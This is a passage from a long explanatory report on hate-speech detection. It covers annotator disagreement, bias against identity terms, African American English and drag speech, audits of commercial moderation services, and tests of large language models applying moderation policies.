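Reading Twitter's definition did change people's views about banning. Participants who had not seen it called 40 percent of the tweets hate speech, on average, but wanted to ban only 18 percent. Evidently many people think a post can be hate speech and still be allowed. Participants who had seen the definition wanted to ban 33 percent, and they gave different answers to the first two questions in only 18 of 500 cases. They seem to have concluded from it that hate speech is whatever Twitter bans, but it does not seem to have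 helped them agree on which tweets those were.

The experiment was small and used a short definition. Twitter's rule prohibited promoting violence against people or directly attacking them because of characteristics such as race and religion, and it left readers to interpret "attack". The result is evidence against brief definitions, but the experiment did not test detailed instructions.

Expertise also affects the labels. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared amateur annotators with feminist and anti-racism activists and found that the amateurs labelled more of the tweets as hate speech. This happened even though both groups had received training, according to *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* by Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026). Gordon and colleagues report that the feminists and the anti-racism activists also differed from each other.

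Agreement is sometimes much higher. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) lists German datasets of offensive language on which two experts reached kappas between 0.68 and 0.78. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a more typical 0.50 for sorting posts into hateful, offensive and neutral. Its annotators agreed more, at 0.67, about whether a hateful post was violent. They reached only 0.25 on which posts were scams, so low agreement is not limited to hate speech. Experienced moderators can disagree too. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a popular Reddit forum whose moderators had a kappa of 0.46 and disagreed on 29 percent of the posts the forum had removed.

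### What better instructions can fix

Sirotkina distinguishes between disagreement that researchers could remove and disagreement that varies with people's identities. The removable kind comes from overlapping categories, missing context, badly designed forms and unreliable annotators. Most datasets contain both kinds, and it's hard to tell how much of each.

The German TikTok project suggests that better task design can improve agreement. In an early trial, annotators judged only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their kappa was 0.175. Hakimi and colleagues then asked annotators first whether the comment referred to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy, and if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively, for example through stereotypes or by blaming them for social problems. Alpha was 0.49 in the next trial and 0.43 in the main round. The comparison is rough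 because the team used a different statistic and dropped two of its eight recruits after a qualification test, but the change of statistic alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

Annotators agreed less on one of the two questions, whether a comment was hostile (alpha of 0.43 to 0.49), than on the other, whether it was about immigration (0.57 to 0.59). Pairs of annotators agreed on 56 to 69 percent of comments about the most contested topics, compared with more than 90 percent for clear-cut ones. Better instructions had helped, but people still disagreed about where criticism of immigration becomes hostility to immigrants.

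Some of the remaining disagreement is carelessness or indecision. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators were inconsistent with their own answers about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. A split vote therefore does not necessarily reflect a difference in values.

Annotators for the HateXplain dataset highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that the annotators were not unanimous on 48.7 percent of the training posts. In the test set, disagreement was most common for posts with the gold label "offensive", at 68 percent, compared with 36 percent for "normal" posts. Where annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58 percent of the pairs who chose different labels had highlighted mostly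 the same words, and some had highlighted exactly the same words.

That suggests they noticed the same thing but drew the line in different places. It's not conclusive, because anyone asked to justify a label for a short post containing a slur will probably highlight the slur. The dataset also has no information on who the annotators were. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell cultural differences from personal ones or rule out mistakes, so the "minority values" in their title are a plausible guess.

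Their evidence about the effect on detectors is stronger. A model trained on the majority labels matched the gold label on 80 percent of the unanimous posts but only 58 percent of the disputed ones. Its confidence still averaged 71 percent when it misclassified posts that had split annotators between "hate speech" and "offensive". Majority voting had removed the annotators' disagreement from the training labels, and the model's predictions then showed more certainty than the annotators had.

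### Disagreement that follows beliefs

In the first study in *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were, then answered questions about their own politics and beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no swearing (for example, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"). Five contained swearing but attacked nobody, and five were harmless posts in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans.

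The table shows how strongly annotators' beliefs correlated with calling the anti-Black posts racist. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Annotator's belief or politics | Correlation with rating anti-Black posts as racist |
|---|---|
| Thinks hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 |
| Conservative rather than liberal | −0.44 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 |
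| Scores high on a scale of racist beliefs | −0.57 |

These are large correlations for a study of attitudes. Annotators' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black annotators found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did (an average of 3.85 out of 5, against 3.59), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they thought the posts were.

No group was more sensitive to every kind of post. Conservatives and people with traditional values, for example, rated the swearing as more offensive. People who scored higher on the racist-beliefs scale were only slightly more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist (a correlation of 0.09). In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators judging each one. Conservatives again rated posts in African American English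 as more racist, and this time also as more offensive. The researchers had expected white annotators to rate these posts more harshly than Black annotators did, but found no difference in either study.

The correlation is partly built into the racist-beliefs scale, which partly measures whether someone denies that racial inequality exists. A person who thinks racism is rare will naturally call fewer posts racist. Sap and colleagues also asked annotators for their personal opinions without giving them a definition, and acknowledge that annotators working from detailed definitions might have varied less.

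Even so, the findings mean that the choice of annotators matters a great deal. A team that hires mostly people who worry about the harm of hate speech will get different gold labels from a team that hires mostly free-speech enthusiasts, even if neither team makes a mistake.

### Do the targets of a slur agree?

One response is to ask the people the language targets. Chance and colleagues did this for three slurs: the n-word, the f-word used against gay men, and the b-word used against women. They recruited 21 annotators from these communities, mostly through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Each labelled 100 posts containing one of the words and received a $45 gift card.

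The annotators judged whether the slur was derogatory or reclaimed, whom it was aimed at and in what context the author had used it. Then they said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would want this if the author did not.

Alpha was no higher than 0.33 for any slur on any question. Agreement was highest on whether the usage was derogatory, with alphas of 0.19 to 0.33. On whether to report a post by a member of the targeted group, alpha was 0.17 to 0.20. For reporting an outsider's use of the n-word, it was −0.06, but that figure may be misleading. If nearly everyone would report such posts, chance agreement is very high, and alpha, like kappa, can fall to zero even when people mostly agree.

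Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post used the b-word for women and said they wanted "a lemonade moment so bad". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, whose 2016 album is called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. A few posts with the homophobic f-word were about cigarettes, the British meaning of the word's short form, and at least one post used the b-word for a dog.

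Annotators also differed over the words themselves. In an interview, one trans annotator said the f-word belonged more to gay men and was not theirs to reclaim. Another annotator had grown up in Nigeria, where people used slurs against gay people more often than the n-word. Chance and colleagues conclude that belonging to a community is not enough to produce a reliable gold label.

Their conclusion is convincing, but these communities are probably less divided than the numbers suggest. The annotators were few and untrained, and they had to imagine who had written each post, which a friend reading the same words in a group chat would know. But a detector that receives only the text also lacks that information, and it still has to classify the post.

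### How many people would accept a detector's verdict?

Developers normally test a detector by comparing its decisions with gold labels. If six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, its gold label is "toxic", and a detector that flags it is marked correct even though four annotators disagreed. Over thousands of comments, a detector can score nearly perfectly while many people reject many of its decisions.

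Gordon and colleagues tried to measure how well a detector agrees with each annotator's opinion, rather than with the majority's. They used Jigsaw's public dataset of 1.8 million comments, which includes about 100,000 cases of an annotator labelling the same comment again. From these they estimated that about 12 percent of labels were not the ones the annotator would usually give. They corrected for this inconsistency before making the comparison, so that annotators' slips would not count as detector errors.

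Researchers scored detectors by ROC AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A popular model's score fell from 0.973 against the majority labels to 0.726 against individual opinions. The researchers also tested a hypothetical detector that always gave the majority's answer. It would score 1 against the majority labels, but it scored only 0.734 against individual opinions. The real model was already close to that limit, so better engineering could hardly have improved its score.

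The imaginary detector's precision was 0.77, meaning that about 23 percent of individual judgements on the comments it flagged were that the comment was fine. It also missed about half of individual judgements that a comment was toxic, because the majority had outvoted the people who made them. Dissenters would therefore accuse even this detector of both over-moderation and under-moderation.

Disagreement was much less of a problem on more factual tasks. An equivalent detector matched 91 percent of individual labels for photographs of things such as cats and cars, and 99.7 percent of those for the meaning of an ambiguous word in a sentence.

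These figures measure how many people would have given the same label, which is not quite the same as how many would accept the decision. Football fans, for example, accept many refereeing decisions they would not have made. The annotators may also differ from the people who use a particular site. Even so, a company that advertises a score of 0.97 for its toxicity detector is reporting how well the detector predicts a majority vote, and customers could easily mistake that for how often users will think the detector is right.

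### Should detectors keep the disagreement?

Perspectivism is the view that annotators' disagreement is information that should be kept rather than averaged away. Sirotkina describes a weak and a strong version. A weak perspectivist accepts that annotators differ and may give some of them more weight, but still produces one label. A strong perspectivist keeps every answer and trains a model to predict how opinions will divide, or what each group will think.

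An argument against majority voting is that it favours the largest group of annotators. In the larger of Sap and colleagues' two samples, 13 percent of participants were Black. If a team drew three annotators at random from such a pool for each post, Black annotators would be the majority on fewer than 5 percent of posts, and the same would be true of posts about Black people.

But keeping every perspective includes keeping those of bigots. If people with racist beliefs see less racism in a post, a perspectivist has to decide whether to preserve their view as a minority opinion or correct it as a bias, and the disagreement alone can't settle which. Xu and Jurgens warn that group identity does not reliably predict how an individual will label a text, so predicting opinions by group is also risky. Models that predict individual annotators do worse on people who often disagree with others, according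 to *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026).

Majority voting does seem to remove some error. Hakimi and colleagues had an expert relabel 120 TikTok comments from their dataset without seeing the earlier labels. The expert agreed with the majority on 88 percent of them, and agreed with individual annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. One expert's labels cannot prove that the dissenters were wrong.

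The most serious objection is that a platform must either leave a post up or act against it, and knowing that 40 percent of annotators find it hateful does not settle which. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should decide in advance what their labels are for. Descriptive annotation asks people what they think, which suits studying their opinions. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply a written rule whether or not they like it, which suits training a detector to enforce that rule consistently. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of a platform that wants to catch only explicit attacks on sexual minorities. It could not use descriptive labels, because people following their own idea of hate would have included veiled attacks as well.

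A written rule only moves the dispute from the annotators to whoever drafts the rule, as a perspectivist could point out, but users can at least read the rule and argue with it. A platform could instead promise to remove any post that 80 percent of a representative panel would call hateful. That rule might be more democratic, but people would have to guess the panel's verdict before posting.

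## How do detectors learn to flag some groups' ordinary speech?

A detector can learn to flag harmless speech even if every label in its training data is right. People who post abuse usually name the group they are attacking, so the name of a frequently abused group may appear mostly in hateful examples. Because the detector learns whatever separates hateful examples from the rest, it treats the name as a sign of hate and gives high scores to posts by group members who are only talking about themselves.

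### A toy detector

Suppose a team trains a simple detector on 1,000 comments, 100 of them hateful. These invented counts show how many comments contain each of three words.

| Word | Hateful comments (of 100) | Harmless comments (of 900) | How many times as common in hateful comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 30 (30%) | 10 (1.1%) | 27 |
| man | 20 (20%) | 90 (10%) | 2 |
| tall | 1 (1%) | 9 (1%) | 1 |

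The overall odds that a comment is hateful are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. For each word in a new comment, the detector multiplies those odds by the figure in the last column. "I", "am" and "a" are equally common in both kinds of comment, so they don't change the odds. For "I am a tall man", the odds are 1/9 × 1 × 2, or 2 to 9, which is a probability of 18 percent. For "I am a gay man", they are 1/9 × 27 × 2, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86 percent and above the default threshold of 80 percent in Coral's comment system.

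The training data included too few harmless comments about gay people, although every comment was labelled correctly. If the team added 90 such comments, with "man" appearing as often as it does in other harmless comments, the score would fall to about 38 percent.

Real datasets can be just as lopsided. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, describe one in which 14 percent of posts were abusive, but almost 80 percent of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. Hartmann and colleagues found in *Lost in Moderation* that 85 percent of the sentences containing neutral words for marginalised groups in the HateXplain dataset were labelled "hate speech".

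Neural networks use context rather than just multiplying odds, but they can learn the same association. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes earlier research showing that detectors built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, relied too heavily on words that name groups and too little on the words around them.

### Words for groups

Researchers call these words identity terms. Lucas Dixon and colleagues (2018) ran the early Jigsaw test in which Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, according to *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019). Perspective's training data came from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where identity terms appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments. Dixon's team applied the remedy from the toy example, adding harmless comments that contained the terms.

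Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, reduced the bias without adding new comments to the training data. They gave some training examples more weight than others, to imitate a dataset in which identity terms did not predict abuse. This did not make the detector much worse at detecting abuse, and the reduction in bias supports the idea that the skewed data had caused the bias.

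*Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, an investigation by the Berlin-based watchdog AlgorithmWatch, found that Perspective scored "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" at 0.32, but only 0.03 when the speaker was a French man. Neither sentence would reach a threshold of 0.8, so most sites would have published both. The difference would matter more for a comment already close to the threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), by a team that again included Dixon, recommends measuring bias across the whole range of scores because results can differ drastically from one threshold to another.

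### How football became a sign of sexism

Detectors can also learn to associate hate with words that have nothing to do with persecuted groups. Abuse is rare on most sites. Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1 to 3 percent of tweets are abusive, so a team that labelled random tweets would spend nearly all its money on harmless ones. Many teams have instead searched for words or topics that attract abuse, so their hateful examples share those topics.

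In 2016, Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published what became the most popular dataset of this kind. Many of its sexist tweets came from arguments about whether women should commentate on football. The words that best predicted abuse in the dataset included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". Wiegand and colleagues trained a detector on the dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It classified 70 percent of them as abusive, although the researchers found at most 5 percent were abusive.

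Two accounts wrote more than 70 percent of the dataset's sexist tweets, and a single account wrote 99 percent of the racist ones. A detector could therefore do well by learning to recognise one person's style and favourite topics. The detector trained on this dataset had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision with the share of abusive posts caught) of 80 out of 100 on tweets from the same dataset, but only 53 to 62 on five others. Detectors trained on two datasets that were closer to random samples scored about 85 on each other's posts.

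In one dataset that researchers collected from Facebook pages on contentious topics, common Arabic names such as Nahid were associated with abuse.

### African American English

A detector can also penalise a group for how its members write. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from African American English (AAE). Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95, although AAE speakers would find the second sentence harmless. "What's up, bro!" scored 0.07, but an equivalent greeting containing the n-word scored 0.90.

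The researchers then trained detectors on two widely used Twitter datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. To identify AAE, they used a program that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words. The table shows how often each detector wrongly applied a label to tweets in AAE and in "white-aligned" English, which is more typical of white Americans.

| Dataset | Label wrongly applied | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
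|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The alarming gap in the first row is for offensive language. For hate speech, the gap was much smaller, and in the smaller dataset it was reversed. On this evidence, the bias would do much more damage on a site that acts against offensive language than on one that acts only against hate speech.

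Some of the bias was already in the labels. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was in, the share of African American English tweets they considered offensive to someone fell from 43 to 33 percent.

Davidson and colleagues looked at more ordinary tweets. They trained simple classifiers, similar to the toy detector, on five Twitter datasets, then compared how the classifiers labeled 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. In nine of eleven comparisons, the AAE tweets were significantly more likely to receive a negative label. This time the gap extended to hate speech. The classifier trained on the 25,000-tweet dataset gave that label to about 5 percent of AAE tweets and 2 percent of white-aligned ones.

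Next, they compared only tweets containing the same word. Among tweets with the n-word spelled with a final "a", the classifier trained on the largest dataset labeled 91 percent of the AAE tweets and 93 percent of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. Despite these similar rates, the results were still very unequal, because the word was 15 times as common in AAE tweets and Black users typically meant nothing hateful by it.

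Single words don't explain the whole gap. Among tweets containing the b-word, the same classifier labelled 7.4 percent of those in AAE as hate speech and 2.7 percent of the others. Davidson and colleagues suspect that it had also learned to associate more innocuous features of AAE with abuse, but did not examine which ones.

### Is the dialect gap an error?

A defender of these detectors could reply that the gap partly reflects how researchers collected and labelled the tweets. Davidson and colleagues themselves provide much of the evidence for this. An earlier team led by Davidson had built the 25,000-tweet dataset by searching Twitter for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate-speech vocabulary. Some terms common in AAE were used more on Twitter than the rest of the list, so the search collected a great deal of AAE. The 46 percent figure therefore applies to harmless AAE tweets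 that contain a term from such a list, not to everything Black people write.

The method for identifying AAE may exaggerate the gap too. If the dialect program treats a word as a sign of AAE and annotators consider the same word offensive, the AAE and "offensive" labels will be correlated whatever the tweet means. Sap and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also testing 5.4 million tweets from people who had reported their race in a survey. Tweets by Black users were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled "offensive" as tweets by white users. The ratio was about two when tweets were sorted by dialect.

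Neither team could check whether the two sets of ordinary tweets contained the same amount of abuse. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. That seems a sensible starting point, but they acknowledge that testing it would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. Speakers of different dialects may also write about different topics. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that some topics in the 100,000-tweet dataset were both disproportionately common in AAE and disproportionately likely to be labeled abusive.

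The reply is right that the gap is not a clean measure of error. But skewed data collection is one of the ways a detector becomes biased, and a Black user whose greeting is removed suffers the same harm even if the cause was a list of search terms. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a detector while discouraging it from using signs of AAE. Its false positive rate on AAE fell substantially and its overall performance hardly changed, which suggests that detectors can find hate speech without much of the association with dialect.

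### Drag queens and white nationalists

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (2021), Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran Perspective on tweets by prominent American drag queens. Perspective gave many of the drag queens' accounts higher toxicity scores than those of white nationalists. In one of the tweets, Darienne Lake congratulated a fellow performer: "So proud of this bitch. Love seeing you on @AmericanIdol."

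Linguists call this mock impoliteness, because the context cancels the insult. Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022) explain in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* that drag queens use it to bond and to develop a thick skin against real abuse. Newcomers to drag can mistake it for malice, and so can strangers on Twitter who see a joke between friends and don't know the convention.

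The comparison with white nationalists is a little unfair because Perspective measures rudeness, not hatred. The study is therefore better evidence that toxicity scores shouldn't be used to find hate speech than that Perspective is biased against gay people in particular. But a high score for a tweet like Lake's would be wrong even by Jigsaw's definition, since it's hard to imagine anyone leaving a discussion because of it. Newer systems still have the problem. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) describes large language models that mistake reclaimed slurs for harmful speech.

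### HateCheck

Developers usually test a detector on posts they held back from its training data. If that data includes few harmless comments about gay people, so will the test, and the detector can score very well while wrongly flagging nearly all of them. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) proposed testing one ability at a time. They drew up 29 tests from earlier research and interviews with civil-society groups, and wrote a set of posts for each.

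Many of the tests contrast hate speech with harmless posts that resemble it. An invented example is the pair "I hate immigrants" and "Anyone who says 'I hate immigrants' should be ashamed". A detector that flags both misclassifies counter-speech as hate speech, even if its overall accuracy is high.

Röttger and colleagues ran the tests on research models and two commercial ones, including Perspective. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the research models were biased in their treatment of several groups, including women, disabled people and immigrants. Perspective had fewer problems and no systematic bias against any group, though it occasionally over-moderated some. That suggests Jigsaw had made progress since 2018. But Perspective still had serious trouble with counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and negated statements (such as saying that somebody does not hate a group).

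HateCheck doesn't cover dialects or implicit hate speech, which attacks a group through stereotypes, irony or coded language instead of slurs. Its posts are also meant to be unambiguous, so a detector that fails a test has a real weakness, but one that passes could still do badly on messier posts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten more languages but left out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages had no direct equivalent of the English examples.

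### The *Lost in Moderation* audit

By 2024, researchers had been publishing evidence of these biases for at least six years. Hartmann and colleagues wanted to know whether companies that sell moderation services had fixed them. For *Lost in Moderation*, they sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI between March and August 2024. They repeated the first two of their three experiments that summer and got consistent results.

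They used posts from four datasets. Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, contains fairly long comments, and HateXplain contains short posts. Hate speech in both is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implicit hate speech. ToxiGen also covers implicit hate speech, but a language model wrote much of its text. Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

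| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

The false positive rates range from 1.2 percent, for Perspective on ToxiGen, to 76.8 percent, for Google on HateXplain. No service did well on everything. Perspective rarely flagged harmless ToxiGen posts, but it missed three quarters of the hateful ones. OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33 percent on ToxiGen may be a mistake, because the accuracy Hartmann and colleagues report for the same test implies a miss rate of about 54 percent.

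Thresholds account for some of these differences. ROC AUC measures performance across all thresholds, and Perspective scored 0.83 on ToxiGen. It could therefore have caught many more hateful posts with a lower threshold, but with more false positives. Changing the threshold would not have helped Google's service much on HateXplain, where its ROC AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

Perspective's results also show why a company's own figures can mislead. Jigsaw reported ROC AUC scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for its models. Hartmann and colleagues also got 0.97 on Jigsaw's own dataset, but Perspective scored between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets.

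#### Swapping one word

Hartmann and colleagues tested directly for bias from identity terms by changing only one term in each sentence. They replaced neutral words for minorities with words for a dominant group, such as "Latino" with "white", in about 25,700 sentences made from Dixon's templates and 9,200 from HateXplain. An unbiased service would give both versions the same score. The advantage of this test is that nobody has to decide whether the sentence is hateful.

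Most minority terms raised the score, especially in harmless sentences. "Gay" had one of the largest effects, raising the score by 0.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Amazon's service had the strongest bias overall, against terms for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's had the least. The effects for women and Black people were fairly small.

Terms for Latinos usually lowered the score, possibly through the same mechanism in reverse. If training data contains few hateful posts about a group, the detector can learn to treat the group's name as a sign that a post is harmless, and so miss more of the abuse its members receive. Consistent with this, "Asian" and "Latin" were among the words that led services to overlook hate speech in HateXplain.

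Google's service wrongly flagged many harmless posts about Muslims, but swapping the identity term barely changed its scores. Hartmann and colleagues think the service may have been reacting to related words such as "Islam" instead.

#### Reading the mistakes

Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives to work out what had gone wrong. They used SHAP, a method that hides words in different combinations to estimate how much each word contributed to the score.

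Neutral sentences that seemed to have been flagged only because they named a group accounted for 27 percent of the codes assigned to Microsoft's false positives, but 6 percent of those assigned to Perspective's. Across the five services, counter-speech accounted for 6 to 9 percent and reclaimed slurs for up to 10 percent. Slurs and plain descriptive statements were also common causes. Reliance on identity terms was therefore one of several problems in 2024, and Perspective had reduced it more than its rivals had.

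Implicit hate speech was among the most common reasons for false negatives, at 19 to 28 percent. Services also missed posts that used an unfamiliar word for the target or contained cheerful words such as "lucky" and "brave". A service that blocks people for mentioning that they are gay can therefore miss a bigoted post that contains no slurs and names nobody.

#### How far to trust the numbers

The results cover English-language posts and the services as they were in 2024. The companies may have changed the services since then, and most disclose little about their models or updates.

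The datasets were also roughly half hateful by design. That doesn't distort the false positive rate, but it makes precision look far better than it would be on a real site. Amazon's result on Civil Comments, the best in the audit, gives a precision of 92 percent when half the comments are hateful. With the same error rates, precision would fall to 39 percent if only 5 percent of comments were hateful.

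Finally, each error rate depends on labels that people could dispute. Hartmann and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using posts on which at least three annotators had agreed, but this leaves out many of the doubtful cases a real site would have to handle. Even then, when they coded the apparent false positives, 2 to 13 percent of the codes, depending on the service, were for posts they judged hateful after all. Another 9 to 17 percent were for posts where they were unsure whether the post was hateful or why the service had flagged it.

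## Do large language models judge hate speech consistently?

A language model usually gives the same verdict when given the same post twice, but different models often disagree. A single model can also treat an insult as hate speech when it names one group and as a personal quarrel when it names another. Language models mostly no longer flag harmless sentences just because they name a minority, as older classifiers did, but they still do badly with reclaimed slurs.

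### Seven systems and a million sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) used a formula to write sentences so they could give every system the same material. Each sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added one of about 55 hostile phrases, such as "are a plague on society". Most also included a call for action against the group, from protest to extermination. The formula produced 958,500 hostile sentences, and they added almost 380,000 positive and neutral ones.

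They ran these through four general-purpose language models, two moderation services and Perspective. The language models all date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them.

| System | What its number measures | Average for hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | Confidence that the text breaks a rule | 0.94 |
| Mistral Large | How hateful the text is, from 1 to 10 | 0.80 |
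| DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | How hateful the text is, from 1 to 10 | Between 0.58 and 0.71 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Confidence that the text breaks a rule | Between 0.58 and 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | How hateful the text is, from 1 to 10 | 0.57 |
| Perspective | Toxicity | 0.51 |

The middle column shows why averages such as 0.94 and 0.51 are not strictly comparable. A moderation service can give a mild insult a high score because the insult very likely breaks a rule, while a language model can follow its instructions and rate the same insult 5 out of 10, which they defined as "moderate hate speech". The two moderation services also use different scales. Mistral's flagged anything above 0.629 and OpenAI's anything above about 0.40, so a sentence that scored 0.5 on both would stay up on a site using Mistral's and come down on a site using OpenAI's.

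A low average isn't necessarily a failure either. The 125 groups include Nazis and racists, and the hostile phrases include mild ones such as "are too sensitive". The formula therefore counts "All Nazis are evil" and "Some Lutherans are too sensitive" as hate speech, though it is sensible for a system to allow both.

The results for particular groups are better evidence of disagreement. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them 0.02, a gap that the difference in scales can't explain. Mistral's service seems to score the group mentioned, while OpenAI's seems to score what the sentence says about it. The systems also disagreed about compliments containing slurs, such as a sentence that uses a slur to name a group but says all its members are great people. When the slur was anti-Black, Claude scored these sentences at least 0.86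 and OpenAI's service at most 0.14. People would probably disagree about them too, since some consider the word an attack in any context.

Systems disagreed least about hostility based on sexual orientation, race and gender, and most about education, class and special interests such as animal rights. This is roughly as expected, because nearly all hate-speech rules cover the first three and few cover education. The disagreement about religion is harder to justify. Almost every definition covers religion, yet the systems' average scores for hostile sentences about Christians ranged from 0.59 to 0.97.

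Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition in the main test, to find out what each model treats as hate speech by default. They had earlier tried ten prompts, some of which defined hate speech, on 1,000 sentences, ten times each. Each model's judgments barely changed, with an alpha above 0.9, a level that human annotators of hate speech rarely come close to.

So each model judges consistently, but a platform that chooses a model also chooses where to draw the line on hate speech. Lelkes complains in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* that technology companies decide what people may say "without any consistent standard". Sites have always had different rules, which is not unfair in itself. It's more worrying that a site could change its rules by switching to another supplier's model, without announcing or even noticing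 the change.

### Giving every model the same rules

If the models disagree because each applies its own default standard, giving them the same rulebook should bring them closer together. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network similar to X, to GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 and two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. No other available study comes closer to testing the strongest 2026 models, though OpenAI and Google have since released better ones.

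The test used 4,000 real posts, many with images. Two researchers labelled each post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two was high (kappa = 0.81), partly because the policy also covers pornography, gore and self-harm. Only some of the harmful posts were hate speech.

The table shows the results for 1,000 randomly chosen posts, of which the researchers judged 27 harmful.

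| System | Harmful posts caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 67% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 | 67% | 42% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 62% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 31% |
| Bluesky's own system | 12% | 100% |

Majumdar and colleagues emphasise that the best model's F1 score was almost three times that of Bluesky's system, 0.60 against 0.22. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. Bluesky's system missed nearly all the harmful posts but never flagged a harmless one, while GPT-5.6's figures imply that it flagged about 35 harmless posts to catch 16 harmful ones. Somebody who cares mainly about over-moderation could reasonably prefer Bluesky's system, even though its F1 score was the worst in the table. The ranking of the models is also uncertain because there were only 27 harmful posts.

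When the models received only a short description of each label, they flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed enforcement rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 scores by up to 25 percent. With the full policy, no model flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified organisations such as newspapers and universities, though those were easy cases.

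Some disagreement remained under the shared rules. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually chose the same label, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated and higher agreement on the rest. When they differed, Gemma often labelled a post "rude" and Qwen labelled it safe. Gemma's explanations tended to cite the policy's definition of rudeness, while Qwen's tended to cite the exceptions. Two human moderators applying the same policy could easily disagree in this way.

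Llama Guard, a model built for safety work, did worse than the general-purpose models. Its F1 score on the random posts was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model Meta adapted to make it, and it still scored lower when given Bluesky's full policy.

### The same sentence about different groups

A model could follow a rulebook well on average and still protect some groups better than others. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) looked for this with HateCheck, the set of short test posts that Röttger and colleagues designed. They used 421 HateCheck sentence templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, each filled in for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

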